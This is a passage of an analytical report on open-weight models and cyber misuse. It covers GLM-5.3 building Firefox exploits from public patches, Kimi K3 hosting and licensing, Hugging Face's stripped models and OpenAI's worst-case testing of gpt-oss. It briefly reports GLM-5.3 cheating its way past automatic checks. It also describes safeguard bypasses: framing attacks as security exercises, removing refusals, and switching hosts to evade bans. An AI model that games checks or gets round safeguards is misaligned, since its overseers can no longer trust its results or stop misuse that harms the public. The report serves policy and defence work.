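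The model had many patches to choose from. Firefox 159, the next version, contained 167 security fixes (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). If one fix in fifty reveals a flaw the model can exploit, and the fixes are independent of one another, the chance of at least one usable flaw among 167 is 1 − 0.98^167, or about 97%. An attacker who can pick any flaw needs a much less capable model than an attacker who has to exploit a particular one.

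For the most recent versions, the model needed a flaw that nobody had made public as well as a published patch. Cornelißen reports that it found the same undisclosed flaw without help in every attempt. Several of the six successes therefore depended on a single flaw, and the attacker might have done much worse if Mozilla had fixed it earlier. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. They expect the fix to make similar attacks considerably harder, but do not know whether it stops them.

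Similar attempts against Chrome used around $100,000 of computing and failed. Ament and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence of Chrome's safety, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded. Even if the whole sum had paid for 100 independent attempts at $1,000 each, 100 failures would be compatible with any success rate from zero to about 3% (one success for every $34,000 spent).

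### What each exploit cost

The $1,000 covers only the computing for a successful attack on one version. In total, Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and the work of building a realistic offline environment. If setting up costs *F* and each exploit then costs *v*, the average cost of *n* exploits is

*F* / *n* + *v*.

Treating the $100,000 as set-up and adding $1,000 for each version gives these averages:

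| Exploits built | Average cost of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | $101,000 |
| 6 | about $17,700 |
| 52 | about $2,900 |
| 100 | $2,000 |

This is a rough reading of the published figures. The true total was above $100,000 and may include the successful attacks, and neither figure covers the researchers' time. However, a criminal could probably set up more cheaply. Ament and colleagues had to make sure that the model saw only what was public on a particular day. Someone attacking the current version of Firefox would not need this restriction, because they have no access to future patches. A second criminal might also copy the first one's set-up for free.

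An exploit for Firefox does not last long. Mozilla released the six versions in about 40 days, so an attacker who wanted an exploit for every version would need a new one roughly every week, at $1,000 each. That would cost about $52,000 a year, plus the set-up. But the same web page works on every visitor who has the vulnerable version. With 10,000 such visitors, a $1,000 exploit would cost ten cents per victim.

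The attacker must still avoid detection and get people to open the page. Xiao and colleagues point out that finding targets, delivering an exploit and evading detection all take time and money. Historically, though, a shortage of experts limited exploit writing more than the other steps. If writing the exploit now costs $1,000, the other steps may account for most of the cost of a campaign.

### Hosted access without intervention

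Ament and colleagues paid hosting providers, including Z.ai itself, for access to GLM-5.3 rather than running it privately. Hosting providers can monitor their customers, but none of these refused a request or stepped in. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, as the espionage group did with Claude in 2025, but they say their activity otherwise looked exactly like a real attacker's.

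These providers had plenty of time to notice the activity. A company with only a 1% chance of spotting it in any given hour would catch 11% of 12-hour attempts and 38% of 48-hour ones. Perhaps the providers had no system for detecting this kind of work, or saw it and took it for legitimate penetration testing.

Stricter providers would make only a limited difference, because their customers could run the model on rented servers instead. If GLM-5.3 needs about as much hardware as GLM-5.2, renting a suitable eight-chip server for two days would cost between about $1,200 and $3,700 at the rents given earlier. If every provider refused, an exploit would therefore cost at most a few thousand dollars more, and the attacker would have to set up the server. Account bans would probably add even less to the cost.

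Anthropic's closed models seem to have stronger safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated tests in which simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on Claude with its safeguards in place. The researchers work for Anthropic, so they were comparing a competitor's model with their own. Attackers can also practise on open-weight models unobserved, and some of the attacks they develop work on closed models too.

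### Where repeated attempts stop paying

Much of the research on repeated attempts goes back to *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested language models on the same problems up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once.

To estimate coverage for a smaller number of attempts, they ran each model *N* times on a problem and counted the *C* successes. If someone picks *k* of those attempts at random, the chance that at least one is a success is

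If *C* of *N* attempts succeed, the probability that a random selection of *k* attempts includes at least one success is 1 − (number of ways to choose *k* of the *N* − *C* failures) / (number of ways to choose *k* of all *N* attempts).

Coverage is the average of this over all the problems. For example, if two attempts out of ten succeed, five of those ten chosen at random include at least one success 78% of the time. The earlier formula for independent attempts gives 67% with the observed 20% success rate. That formula tends to underestimate coverage when *N* is small.

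One of their tests used 300 real faults in published software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open-weight model, fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result from any system until then was 43%. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model fixed more faults than one attempt with OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cost less than a third as much. These models are long out of date, but this is an early example of extra attempts making up for a cheap open-weight model's lower ability.

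Brown and colleagues found that coverage *c* after *k* attempts often roughly follows

*c* ≈ exp(*a* *k*^*b*),

where *a* and *b* are negative numbers that depend on the model and the task. Fitting the curve to the two DeepSeek results gives *a* ≈ −1.84 and *b* ≈ −0.21. It then predicts 27% for five attempts, close to the 29.6% they measured, and 70% for 2,500, which they did not try. At their price of 0.72 cents per attempt, the returns fall quickly:

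| Attempts per fault | Faults fixed | Total cost | Cost of each additional fault fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.6% | $11 | $0.12 |
| 250 | 56% | $540 | about $7 |
| 2,500 (projected) | 70% | $5,400 | about $120 |

The returns from more attempts fall because models solve the easy problems first. A model may never solve some problems. Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of the programming contest problems in the study even after 10,000 attempts at each.

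Repetition also helps only if someone can identify the successful attempts. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts by a small Llama model from 100 to 10,000 on a set of mathematics problems, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they had to choose one answer per problem without knowing which was right, by taking the most common answer or using another model to score them, the share answered correctly rose at best from 40.5% to 41.4%.

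Exploits are much easier to check, so no person has to read thousands of failed attempts. In the Firefox experiment, an exploit succeeded if the file reached the attacker. When a patch is available, the attacker can make the check stricter by running the same exploit on the patched version. If it works only on the old version, it almost certainly uses the flaw that the patch removed.

An automatic check can still mislead, because a model may pass it without doing the task. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 did this in some of Irregular's tests. An attacker whose check is easy to fool pays for exploits that fail on real computers.

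### Anthropic's study of recently patched flaws

Four months before the Epoch AI experiment, Xiao and colleagues tested six of Anthropic's own models on 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programs inside web pages. They gave each model one patch at a time and first asked it to crash the unpatched program by triggering the flaw. With three attempts per flaw, Claude Opus 4.5 triggered 2 of the 18, Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and Mythos Preview triggered 14.

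The models differed more in turning crashes into working exploits. Mythos Preview built eight exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other two models built none. To count, an exploit had to read a random secret from a file that programs in web pages cannot normally reach, and fail on the patched version.

Three attempts give only a rough idea of what a model can do. A model that can trigger a flaw one time in ten will fail in all three attempts 73% of the time, but will fail in all fifty attempts only about 0.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran the three best models fifty times on each flaw. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws every time, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each triggered only one every time.

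The researchers repeated the study on 21 flaws in Windows. Its source code is not public, so the models had to work from the compiled programs before and after the patch. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the computer. All the attempts together cost $15,700, or about $2,000 per success. Opus 4.8 came close several times but never succeeded.

The $2,000 and Epoch AI's $1,000 are prices for different tasks. GLM-5.3 had to attack a whole browser and find the useful patches itself, but it could choose which flaw to exploit, whereas Mythos Preview had to exploit the flaw it was given. GLM-5.3 also had a much larger token budget. At the price AISI used for GLM-5.2, $1,000 would buy about two billion tokens, while Xiao and colleagues allowed three million per attempt on Firefox. The two studies therefore cannot show which model is better at developing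 exploits.

The results do show a change in who can search for exploits this way. Xiao and colleagues switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, and only selected partners could use Mythos Preview, but anyone has been able to download GLM-5.3 since August.

### Defenders running the same search

A defender can run a model on the same code as many times as an attacker would and fix the flaws it finds. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for two weeks and found 22 flaws, 14 of them serious. Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws the model had found.

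Defenders can stop earlier than attackers because they need only enough evidence to locate the flaw, not a complete exploit. They can also test each layer of protection separately. A browser runs web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted area meant to limit the damage a malicious page can do. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes tests in which the model could start from the assumption that an attacker already controlled the inside of the sandbox and look only for ways out. Mozilla found that this approach covered the sandbox far more thoroughly than fuzzing, the older method of feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs.

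The flaws that an attacker's model finds most reliably are also the cheapest for a defender to find. GLM-5.3 found the unpublished Firefox flaw in every attempt, so Mozilla could probably have found it with one or two similar searches. If a flaw turns up in only 1% of attempts, a defender would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it, or $300,000 at $1,000 each, while an attacker might find it on the first. Mozilla had been searching with stronger models since February and had apparently missed this flaw, so using a better model does not guarantee that a search will find every flaw.

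Finding more flaws also gives attackers more patches to read. Epoch AI (2026) reports that notable organisations published around 1,550 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can use some patches to exploit flaws that more capable models discovered. The open-weight model might never have found those flaws without the patches, which show where they are.

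Mozilla has responded by shortening the gap. Since September it has released a main version of Firefox every two weeks instead of every month (Sneddon, 2026, *Firefox is getting updates twice as fast from September*). It also publishes smaller updates in between, so Firefox users now get an update every week, as Chrome users do. The gap is still days long, which is enough for an attacker whose model needs 12 to 48 hours. Mozilla cannot easily shorten it to less than half a day, because browsers need several days of testing before release and some users put off installing updates.

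Software developers can also reveal less about the flaws they repair. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla keeps reports of repaired flaws private until most users have updated. It has also gone back to withholding the tests that check whether a flaw has returned, because such a test can show an attacker how to trigger the flaw. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping the patches themselves private until they are ready to ship. The drawback for open-source projects is that outside programmers cannot check a patch while it is private.

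Mozilla's newest idea is to publish patches for different layers of protection at different times. An attacker usually needs one flaw to take control of the part of the browser that handles a web page and another to escape the sandbox. If the public patches at any moment reveal only one of the two, the attacker has to find the other without a hint. Antipov reports that Mozilla has not set a date for the change and does not want it to slow down repairs. In October, GLM-5.3 found the other flaw it needed without a hint, so the plan depends on Mozilla finding such flaws first.

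Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall. Browsers are a favourable case for defence because they update themselves and need only a restart. Even well-managed office computers take longer to update. Xiao and colleagues note that Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Routers and phones often wait weeks or months for an update, and medical devices and factory controls may have to wait for scheduled maintenance. An exploit for one of these devices could stay useful for much longer than a week, which would spread its cost over many more victims.

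## Who can still intervene after release: Kimi K3, hosting companies and model libraries

None of the hosting companies in the Firefox experiment stopped it, although they could have. Such companies matter more as open-weight models get larger, because the largest no longer fit on hardware that most people own. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2. Moonshot began selling access to it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Almost everyone who uses a downloaded copy needs a hosting company or rented machines.

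### What Kimi K3 could do

AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing bodies, published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. They tested K3 on the simulated company network and ExploitBench, both of which they had already used on GLM-5.2. A full exploit in ExploitBench lets the attacker run any code on the target.

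| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full exploits in 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one run out of ten, while the two best US models completed it in six and seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%, so an attacker might need anywhere from two or three runs to several hundred per success. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone directs it and gives it access. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

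K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so its customers already had a model that would attempt them. Ordinary customers of the US models get less help than the table suggests, because the testers had again switched off those models' outer safeguards.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, which would help explain why K3 is so much worse at writing exploits than at other programming. It also reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying from Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so the copied answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but few exploits. The accusation is unproven, and Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when K3 appeared, leaving little time to copy it.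 If the accusation is true, Anthropic's safeguards limited the abilities of an open-weight model that Anthropic never controlled.

### What it takes to run the model

Moonshot stores most of K3's weights at about half a byte each, and the download is 1.56 terabytes. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning most of its weights are in groups called experts. Each layer with experts has 896 of them, and each token passes through only 16. A token therefore uses about 104 billion weights instead of 2.8 trillion. This reduces the computation needed but not the memory, because the next token may need different experts.

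The best consumer graphics cards hold 32 gigabytes, so K3 would fill about fifty of them. A home computer could instead keep the weights on disk and read the ones it needs, but it would have to read 52 gigabytes for every token. At ten gigabytes a second, a fast speed for a home disk, each token would take about five seconds, so the computer could generate about 17,000 a day. AISI and CAISI allowed K3 up to 100 million tokens per run. Even if the model wrote only a hundredth of those and processing the rest took no time, one run would last two months.

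vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of widely used software for running models, recommends a server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X. At the rents given earlier, eight B300s cost between $28 and $87 an hour. Older chips also work. The cloud company behind Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) ran the model on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, the day after Moonshot published the weights.

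Hyperstack needed exactly 32 H100s because the software splits every layer evenly among the chips. K3 has 96 attention heads, the parts of a layer that relate one token to others, and each layer works with lists of 7,168 numbers. The number of chips has to divide both 96 and 7,168, and 32 is the largest number that does. Sixteen also divides both, but each H100 would then have to hold 91 gibibytes of weights, and it has only 79 gibibytes of memory.

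Companies outside the United States are also possible suppliers. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a set of instructions for another program that runs models, also covers Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei. An organisation can also buy a server instead of renting one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page on Dell's model site lists a Dell server that can run the model. Such servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a state or a large criminal group can afford.

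### Companies that sell access

For K3's first eleven days, Moonshot could ban a user from the model completely. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's price. Each provider can monitor and ban its own customers.

A banned customer needs only to open an account with another host and change a few settings, because many hosts accept requests in the same format. People can therefore do whatever the least strict host allows. If seven hosts each had an independent 80% chance of screening their customers well, there would be only a 21% chance that all seven did. Some companies compete by offering fewer restrictions. Featherless' *Best Uncensored AI Models 2026* (2026) advertises models with their safeguards removed, which customers can use immediately without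 downloading anything.

Moonshot kept one form of influence over the hosts through its licence. A company that sells access to K3 must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together took in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that this requirement covers almost every cloud platform that resells models. The licence conditions that the news site TechInformed describes are commercial and do not deal with misuse. Moonshot could still use these agreements to require hosts to screen requests, and threaten to end the agreement with any host that didn't.

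The agreements may be more useful to governments than to Moonshot. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that US courts might treat downloading a model as an exempt transfer of information, which the government could not easily block. A contract with a Chinese company is much more clearly a transaction. As Interconnected explains, the Commerce Department could try to prohibit such a contract under its powers over dealings with foreign adversaries, or the government could put Moonshot on a sanctions list. Either measure could remove K3 from the large American platforms.

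Neither licence condition would apply to someone who runs K3 privately, because internal use is exempt. Small hosts fall below the revenue limit, and a host set up to serve criminals would ignore the licence anyway. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, requires its users to follow a policy on prohibited uses. This gives it grounds to act against a hosting company, which can be identified and located, but it has the same difficulty acting against private users that Stability AI had with its image generator.

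### Companies that rent out hardware

A company that rents out machines knows less about how its customers use a model than a company that hosts the model for them. Hyperstack, for example, requires an account and billing details before a customer can start a machine. It can also see which chips customers use, for how long and how much data they move, but it can't normally see their prompts.

In Hyperstack's test, four machines each downloaded all 1.56 terabytes of K3. A rental company that noticed this pattern could guess that the customer was running K3, but it could not tell whether the customer was a hospital or a hacker, since both would download the same files and use the same chips heavily. To find out more, it would have to inspect the customer's machines, and many customers rent their own machines so that no one else reads their data.

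A hosting company can switch the machines off if the police or a victim complains, which ends any attack under way. The attacker can then set the model up again elsewhere. Hyperstack took about 32 minutes to download the files and another 11 to get the model running, and those 43 minutes would cost about $46 in rent at $64 an hour. Finding another 32 suitable chips and opening an account with a false or stolen identity would probably take longer. These obstacles may stop an amateur, but a professional can plan for them.

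### Hugging Face and stripped models

Model libraries handle the weights before anyone runs them. A library can see who uploads a model, how they describe it and how often people download it, but not how people use it afterwards. Hugging Face, the largest library, had more than 3 million models and 18 million users when NVIDIA agreed to buy it for $12.9 billion, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Huang, who runs NVIDIA, promised to keep the library open to every model builder.

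Hugging Face can remove files and close accounts. Its policy forbids content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Uploaders must also "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people use their models to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

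*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the library held more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. That is only about one in 460 of its models. Uploaders choose the labels themselves, so the count misses stripped models whose names don't reveal the change, and it may include some models that still refuse many requests.

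In early October Hugging Face took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up others that uploaders marketed for the same purpose, and did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it treated them differently. The creator of the deleted model still offered another stripped GLM-5.3, which he said refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. He also offered a version of K3.1, a successor to K3, that he described as "unrestricted". If that description is accurate, K3's size did not prevent someone from stripping its successor within a few months.

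Hugging Face's policy makes it difficult to decide which models to allow. A model modified to answer every request will write malicious code, but so will many unmodified models, and its maker may not have designed it for that purpose. An uploader can keep the same weights and delete the word "offensive" from the description. A rule based on what the model does would be harder to evade, but somebody would have to test thousands of models and decide how much help with malicious code to allow.

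An outside company scans uploads to Hugging Face for code that could harm the downloader's device, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. A stripped model can pass this scan. Users can also flag content that breaks the rules, as Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes, but people who went looking for a stripped model have little reason to report it.

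People who use these models disagree about whether the library should ban them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), which summarises Stokel-Walker's article, also reports Weidmann's claim that most of the demand comes from legitimate researchers. Nobody has published a count that would confirm this. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that defenders use models without refusals to investigate flaws. He objects to offering them to everyone because far fewer criminals could remove the refusals themselves than can download a finished copy.

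### What happens when a library removes a model

Removing a model from one library does not remove it from the others. In November 2026, security researchers found five collections of model files on Hugging Face that carried attacks on the people who downloaded them. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but an identical copy of one file was still available from another library, Ollama. In *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, Cornelißen (2026) reports seeing 173 downloads of the copy, which he recognised by its hash, a code calculated from the file's contents. Libraries could share a list of hashes, as technology companies do for abuse images, but changing a single weight gives the file a new hash.

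Users can also organise to save models before a ban takes effect. In May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors, the image-generator library Civitai announced that it would remove models made to imitate real people. Users then copied about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Enthusiasts also share stripped language models over peer-to-peer networks, where no library can delete them, according to a December 2026 post on the developer forum PyTorchKR.

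Removal still makes a model harder to find, especially a large one. Anyone can store an image generator of a few gigabytes, but a copy of K3 fills most of a two-terabyte disk and takes about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. Fewer people will therefore keep spare copies of K3 and offer them to strangers, though a well-funded group needs only one copy.

### Duties for hosting companies

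Governments could require every host to identify its customers, screen their requests for signs of an attack and keep records of suspicious requests. They could ask for stronger checks on anyone who wants a model with its safeguards removed or rents enough chips to run a model the size of K3. Hosts could also warn one another about banned customers, which would make it harder for those customers to switch hosts.

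Privacy is the most serious objection. Many businesses choose a host because it promises not to keep their data, and a store of medical or legal requests would attract thieves. Even if a host screened requests automatically and kept only those the classifier flagged, its staff would mostly be reading the work of honest customers, because attackers are rare. In the earlier example, about nine in ten flagged requests were innocent.

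Screening also adds proportionally more to the price of the cheapest models. If a classifier costs ten cents per million tokens, and 5 million of the 100 million tokens in a long run are text that it hasn't already checked, screening adds 50 cents. That is about 1% of the price of a GLM-5.2 run but 42% of the $1.19 that DeepSeek charges for a V4-Pro run. A host that skipped screening could undercut its competitors, so a voluntary standard would probably not last long. A legal duty to screen would avoid that problem within one country but give hosts abroad a price advantage.

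Researchers and defenders would lose some access too. Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026, when an AI agent system broke into its network. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published on the company's own site, recounts that staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed models through commercial services, which did not work. They had to submit large volumes of real attack material, which a classifier can easily mistake for an attack. If every host screened like the strictest closed developer, defenders without their own servers would have no alternative. Verified accounts for security teams would help if hosts could approve them before an emergency.

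Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped establish how to strip safeguards from models, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like an option between full developer control and the removal of almost every safeguard, so that researchers could adapt a model to their work without making it answer everything. Such an option might satisfy many legitimate users of stripped models and leave hosts with fewer users to check.

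### Why size is a weak barrier

All these duties depend on people needing someone else's machines. Smaller models reduce that need, and K3 can help people make them. In distillation, a developer collects a large model's answers and trains a smaller one to imitate them. A billion tokens of K3's answers would cost $15,000 at Moonshot's price, or the developer could generate them on rented chips. Once the small model is published, everyone else can download it and run it at home, so only the developer ever deals with a host or rental company.

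Anthropic can at least try to block attempts to collect exploits from Claude. Nobody can block someone who runs K3 privately, and K3 does attempt to write exploits. A smaller model trained on K3's output would not learn everything, because it has less room for specialised knowledge. It also could not learn full exploits from K3, which produced none in 41 tasks. Even if it handled short tasks well, it might fail partway through a 32-step attack.

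Other developers may also match a large model with a smaller one without copying it. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, a month after K3's. According to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model can run in 217 gigabytes of memory, about a seventh of the size of K3's weights, and Z.ai reports that it scores 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 32% for K3. Z.ai's figure for the older GLM-5.2 agrees with AISI and CAISI's, which makes the comparison more credible.

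The 217-gigabyte version is probably heavily compressed and may not reach that score. It is still too large for an ordinary home computer, but some expensive desktops have enough memory. Identity checks on people who rent enough chips to run K3 would not apply to someone who owns one of those desktops.

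## Testing a model at its worst before release: OpenAI's gpt-oss

Nobody checks the identity of a person who runs a model on their own computer, so a developer has to judge how dangerous the model is before publishing its weights. Developers of earlier open-weight models usually reported how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this only measures the model as released, which an attacker can alter. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, they tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible, and then tested the result.

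### How the test works

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals to see what it could already do, and retrained it to try to teach it new harmful skills. They cut refusals to nearly zero with little loss of ability, then trained one copy to be good at biology and another at hacking. They kept these copies private and described their methods only in outline.

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. If a model stays below a danger level after an attack like this, it should also stay below that level when anyone less capable misuses it.

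The danger level came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling hazardous abilities. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues asked whether gpt-oss could reach that level (its total risk) and whether it would add much to what people could already do with other open-weight models (its marginal risk). A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

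### Biology

Several of the tests measured how well the model could spot mistakes in laboratory work, because a novice who follows a protocol will eventually have an experiment fail and need to find out why. The retrained copy could search the web while it answered.

| Test | Compared with human experts | Compared with OpenAI's o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions on creating biological threats | Better | Worse | About the same |
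| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | Worse than the experts' most common answers | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Worse than the median expert | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek's R1 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Worse than a strong expert | Worse | Clearly better |

OpenAI had already judged o3, a closed model, to be below High, so a model no better than o3 should be below High too. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the retrained copy averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points above R1.

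The argument depends on o3 being a good basis for comparison and on the tests covering the skills that matter. The tests measured the model's answers, not how much a novice could achieve with its help, and most of the questions were harmless substitutes for the real task. The model's poor results on finding errors are still fairly reassuring, because that is the practical work where a novice would most need help.

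In most of these comparisons, Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open-weight models or give them web access. This makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, so the resulting estimate of its marginal risk is cautious. But the comparisons don't show how dangerous the other models would be with the same retraining and web access.

### Hacking

The team tested hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the professional-level challenges, the retrained copy scored three percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The team also tested models on five simulated networks, four of them easy, and no model completed any unaided.

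Retraining helped much less with hacking than with biology. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web searches rarely turned up anything useful. Most of the failures had little to do with security and happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or abandoned a promising approach too early. Those weaknesses tend to disappear as models get better at long tasks, so a later model could become a much better hacker without any hostile retraining.

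Wallace and colleagues also estimated what repeated attempts would achieve. They fitted the results to

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*),

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, *k* is the number of attempts and *α* allows for attempts that fail in similar ways. If *α* is 1, this is the formula for independent attempts. If *α* were 0.5, 367 attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones. From the fitted curve, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set.

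They thought that needing so many attempts would deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live network, but not a well-funded one searching public code in private. Fourteen months later, GLM-5.3 ran that kind of private search on Firefox for about $1,000 per version.

### Outside advice and the decision to publish

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the AI testing organisation METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. These outside reviewers received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and tests, and an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent.

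OpenAI improved the study on the reviewers' advice by adding the test on unpublished protocols, which no model could have seen in training, and by separating refusals from failures due to lack of ability. It declined to rerun every test with a set-up that generates several attempts and keeps the best, because it expected little gain. This was the most important suggestion it rejected, since a stronger set-up is one of the easiest things for an attacker to add later.

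According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, OpenAI delayed the release in July for more safety testing. Its internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either subject, even after hostile retraining. OpenAI then published the weights, a decision nobody outside the company had the power to overrule.

### How long the result holds

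A failed attempt to make a model dangerous is more informative when the attempt was thorough. OpenAI's attempt was unusually strong because it used the company's own best training software, which few attackers could match. But Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was limited and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used fairly simple tools and did not try restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. A developer that wants to release a model also has little incentive to look for evidence against releasing it.

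In biology, most of the improvement came from removing the model's refusals and letting it browse the web. An attacker can get both for far less than a million dollars, since models with their refusals removed are free to download. The expensive part of the attack added less, so the gap between what an amateur and the imagined attacker could get from the model may be quite small.

Retraining tools also keep improving after the test. When Meta published the weights of its Muse Spark Open model in October 2026, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software the same day for retraining it. Honest businesses need such software to adapt the model, but it also saves attackers work. If the price of computing halved every two years, a retraining run that cost $1 million in 2025 would cost $250,000 in 2029, and only one attacker would have to pay for it.

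A developer can repeat the test every year with newer tools, but if a model fails after release, the developer can only warn people. Requiring a safety margin before release would be safer. If better tools are likely to add ten points to a model's score while people are still using it, a model that scores five points below the danger level should not pass.

### A baseline that rises with each release

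OpenAI's estimate of the marginal risk of publishing gpt-oss fell during the study, although gpt-oss itself had not become less capable. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with R1, and the retrained copy performed better. Then two Chinese companies published stronger models, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that they roughly matched gpt-oss in biology.

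That conclusion was reasonable for a single release. If a criminal can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one achieves little. But the same reasoning can justify a long series of releases. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60, the best open-weight model scores 45, and every developer is willing to release a model that scores up to four points above the best one already published. Developers could then release models scoring 49, 53, 57 and 61, each only four points above the last, and the fourth would be dangerous.

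Whether a release passes depends on the baseline. A limit of four points above the original 45 would have stopped the second release, while a fixed limit of 60 would have stopped only the fourth. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to consider total risk as well as marginal risk. They also expect that even small open-weight models may reach the High threshold if progress continues at a similar pace.

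Three releases in the summer of 2026 show how quickly the baseline can change. The scores are from ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to write exploits for the Chrome browser. The first two scores come from UK AISI / CAISI, and Z.ai reported the third.

| Model | Weights published | Score | Points above the previous model | Points above GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 24% | – | – |
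| Kimi K3 | 27 July | 32% | 8 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August | 54.4% | 22 | 30 |

Moonshot could have argued that K3 was only a modest step beyond GLM-5.2. Z.ai could not easily argue the same for GLM-5.3, but that model's increase looks smaller when compared with K3 than with GLM-5.2. The best of these scores more than doubled in ten weeks.

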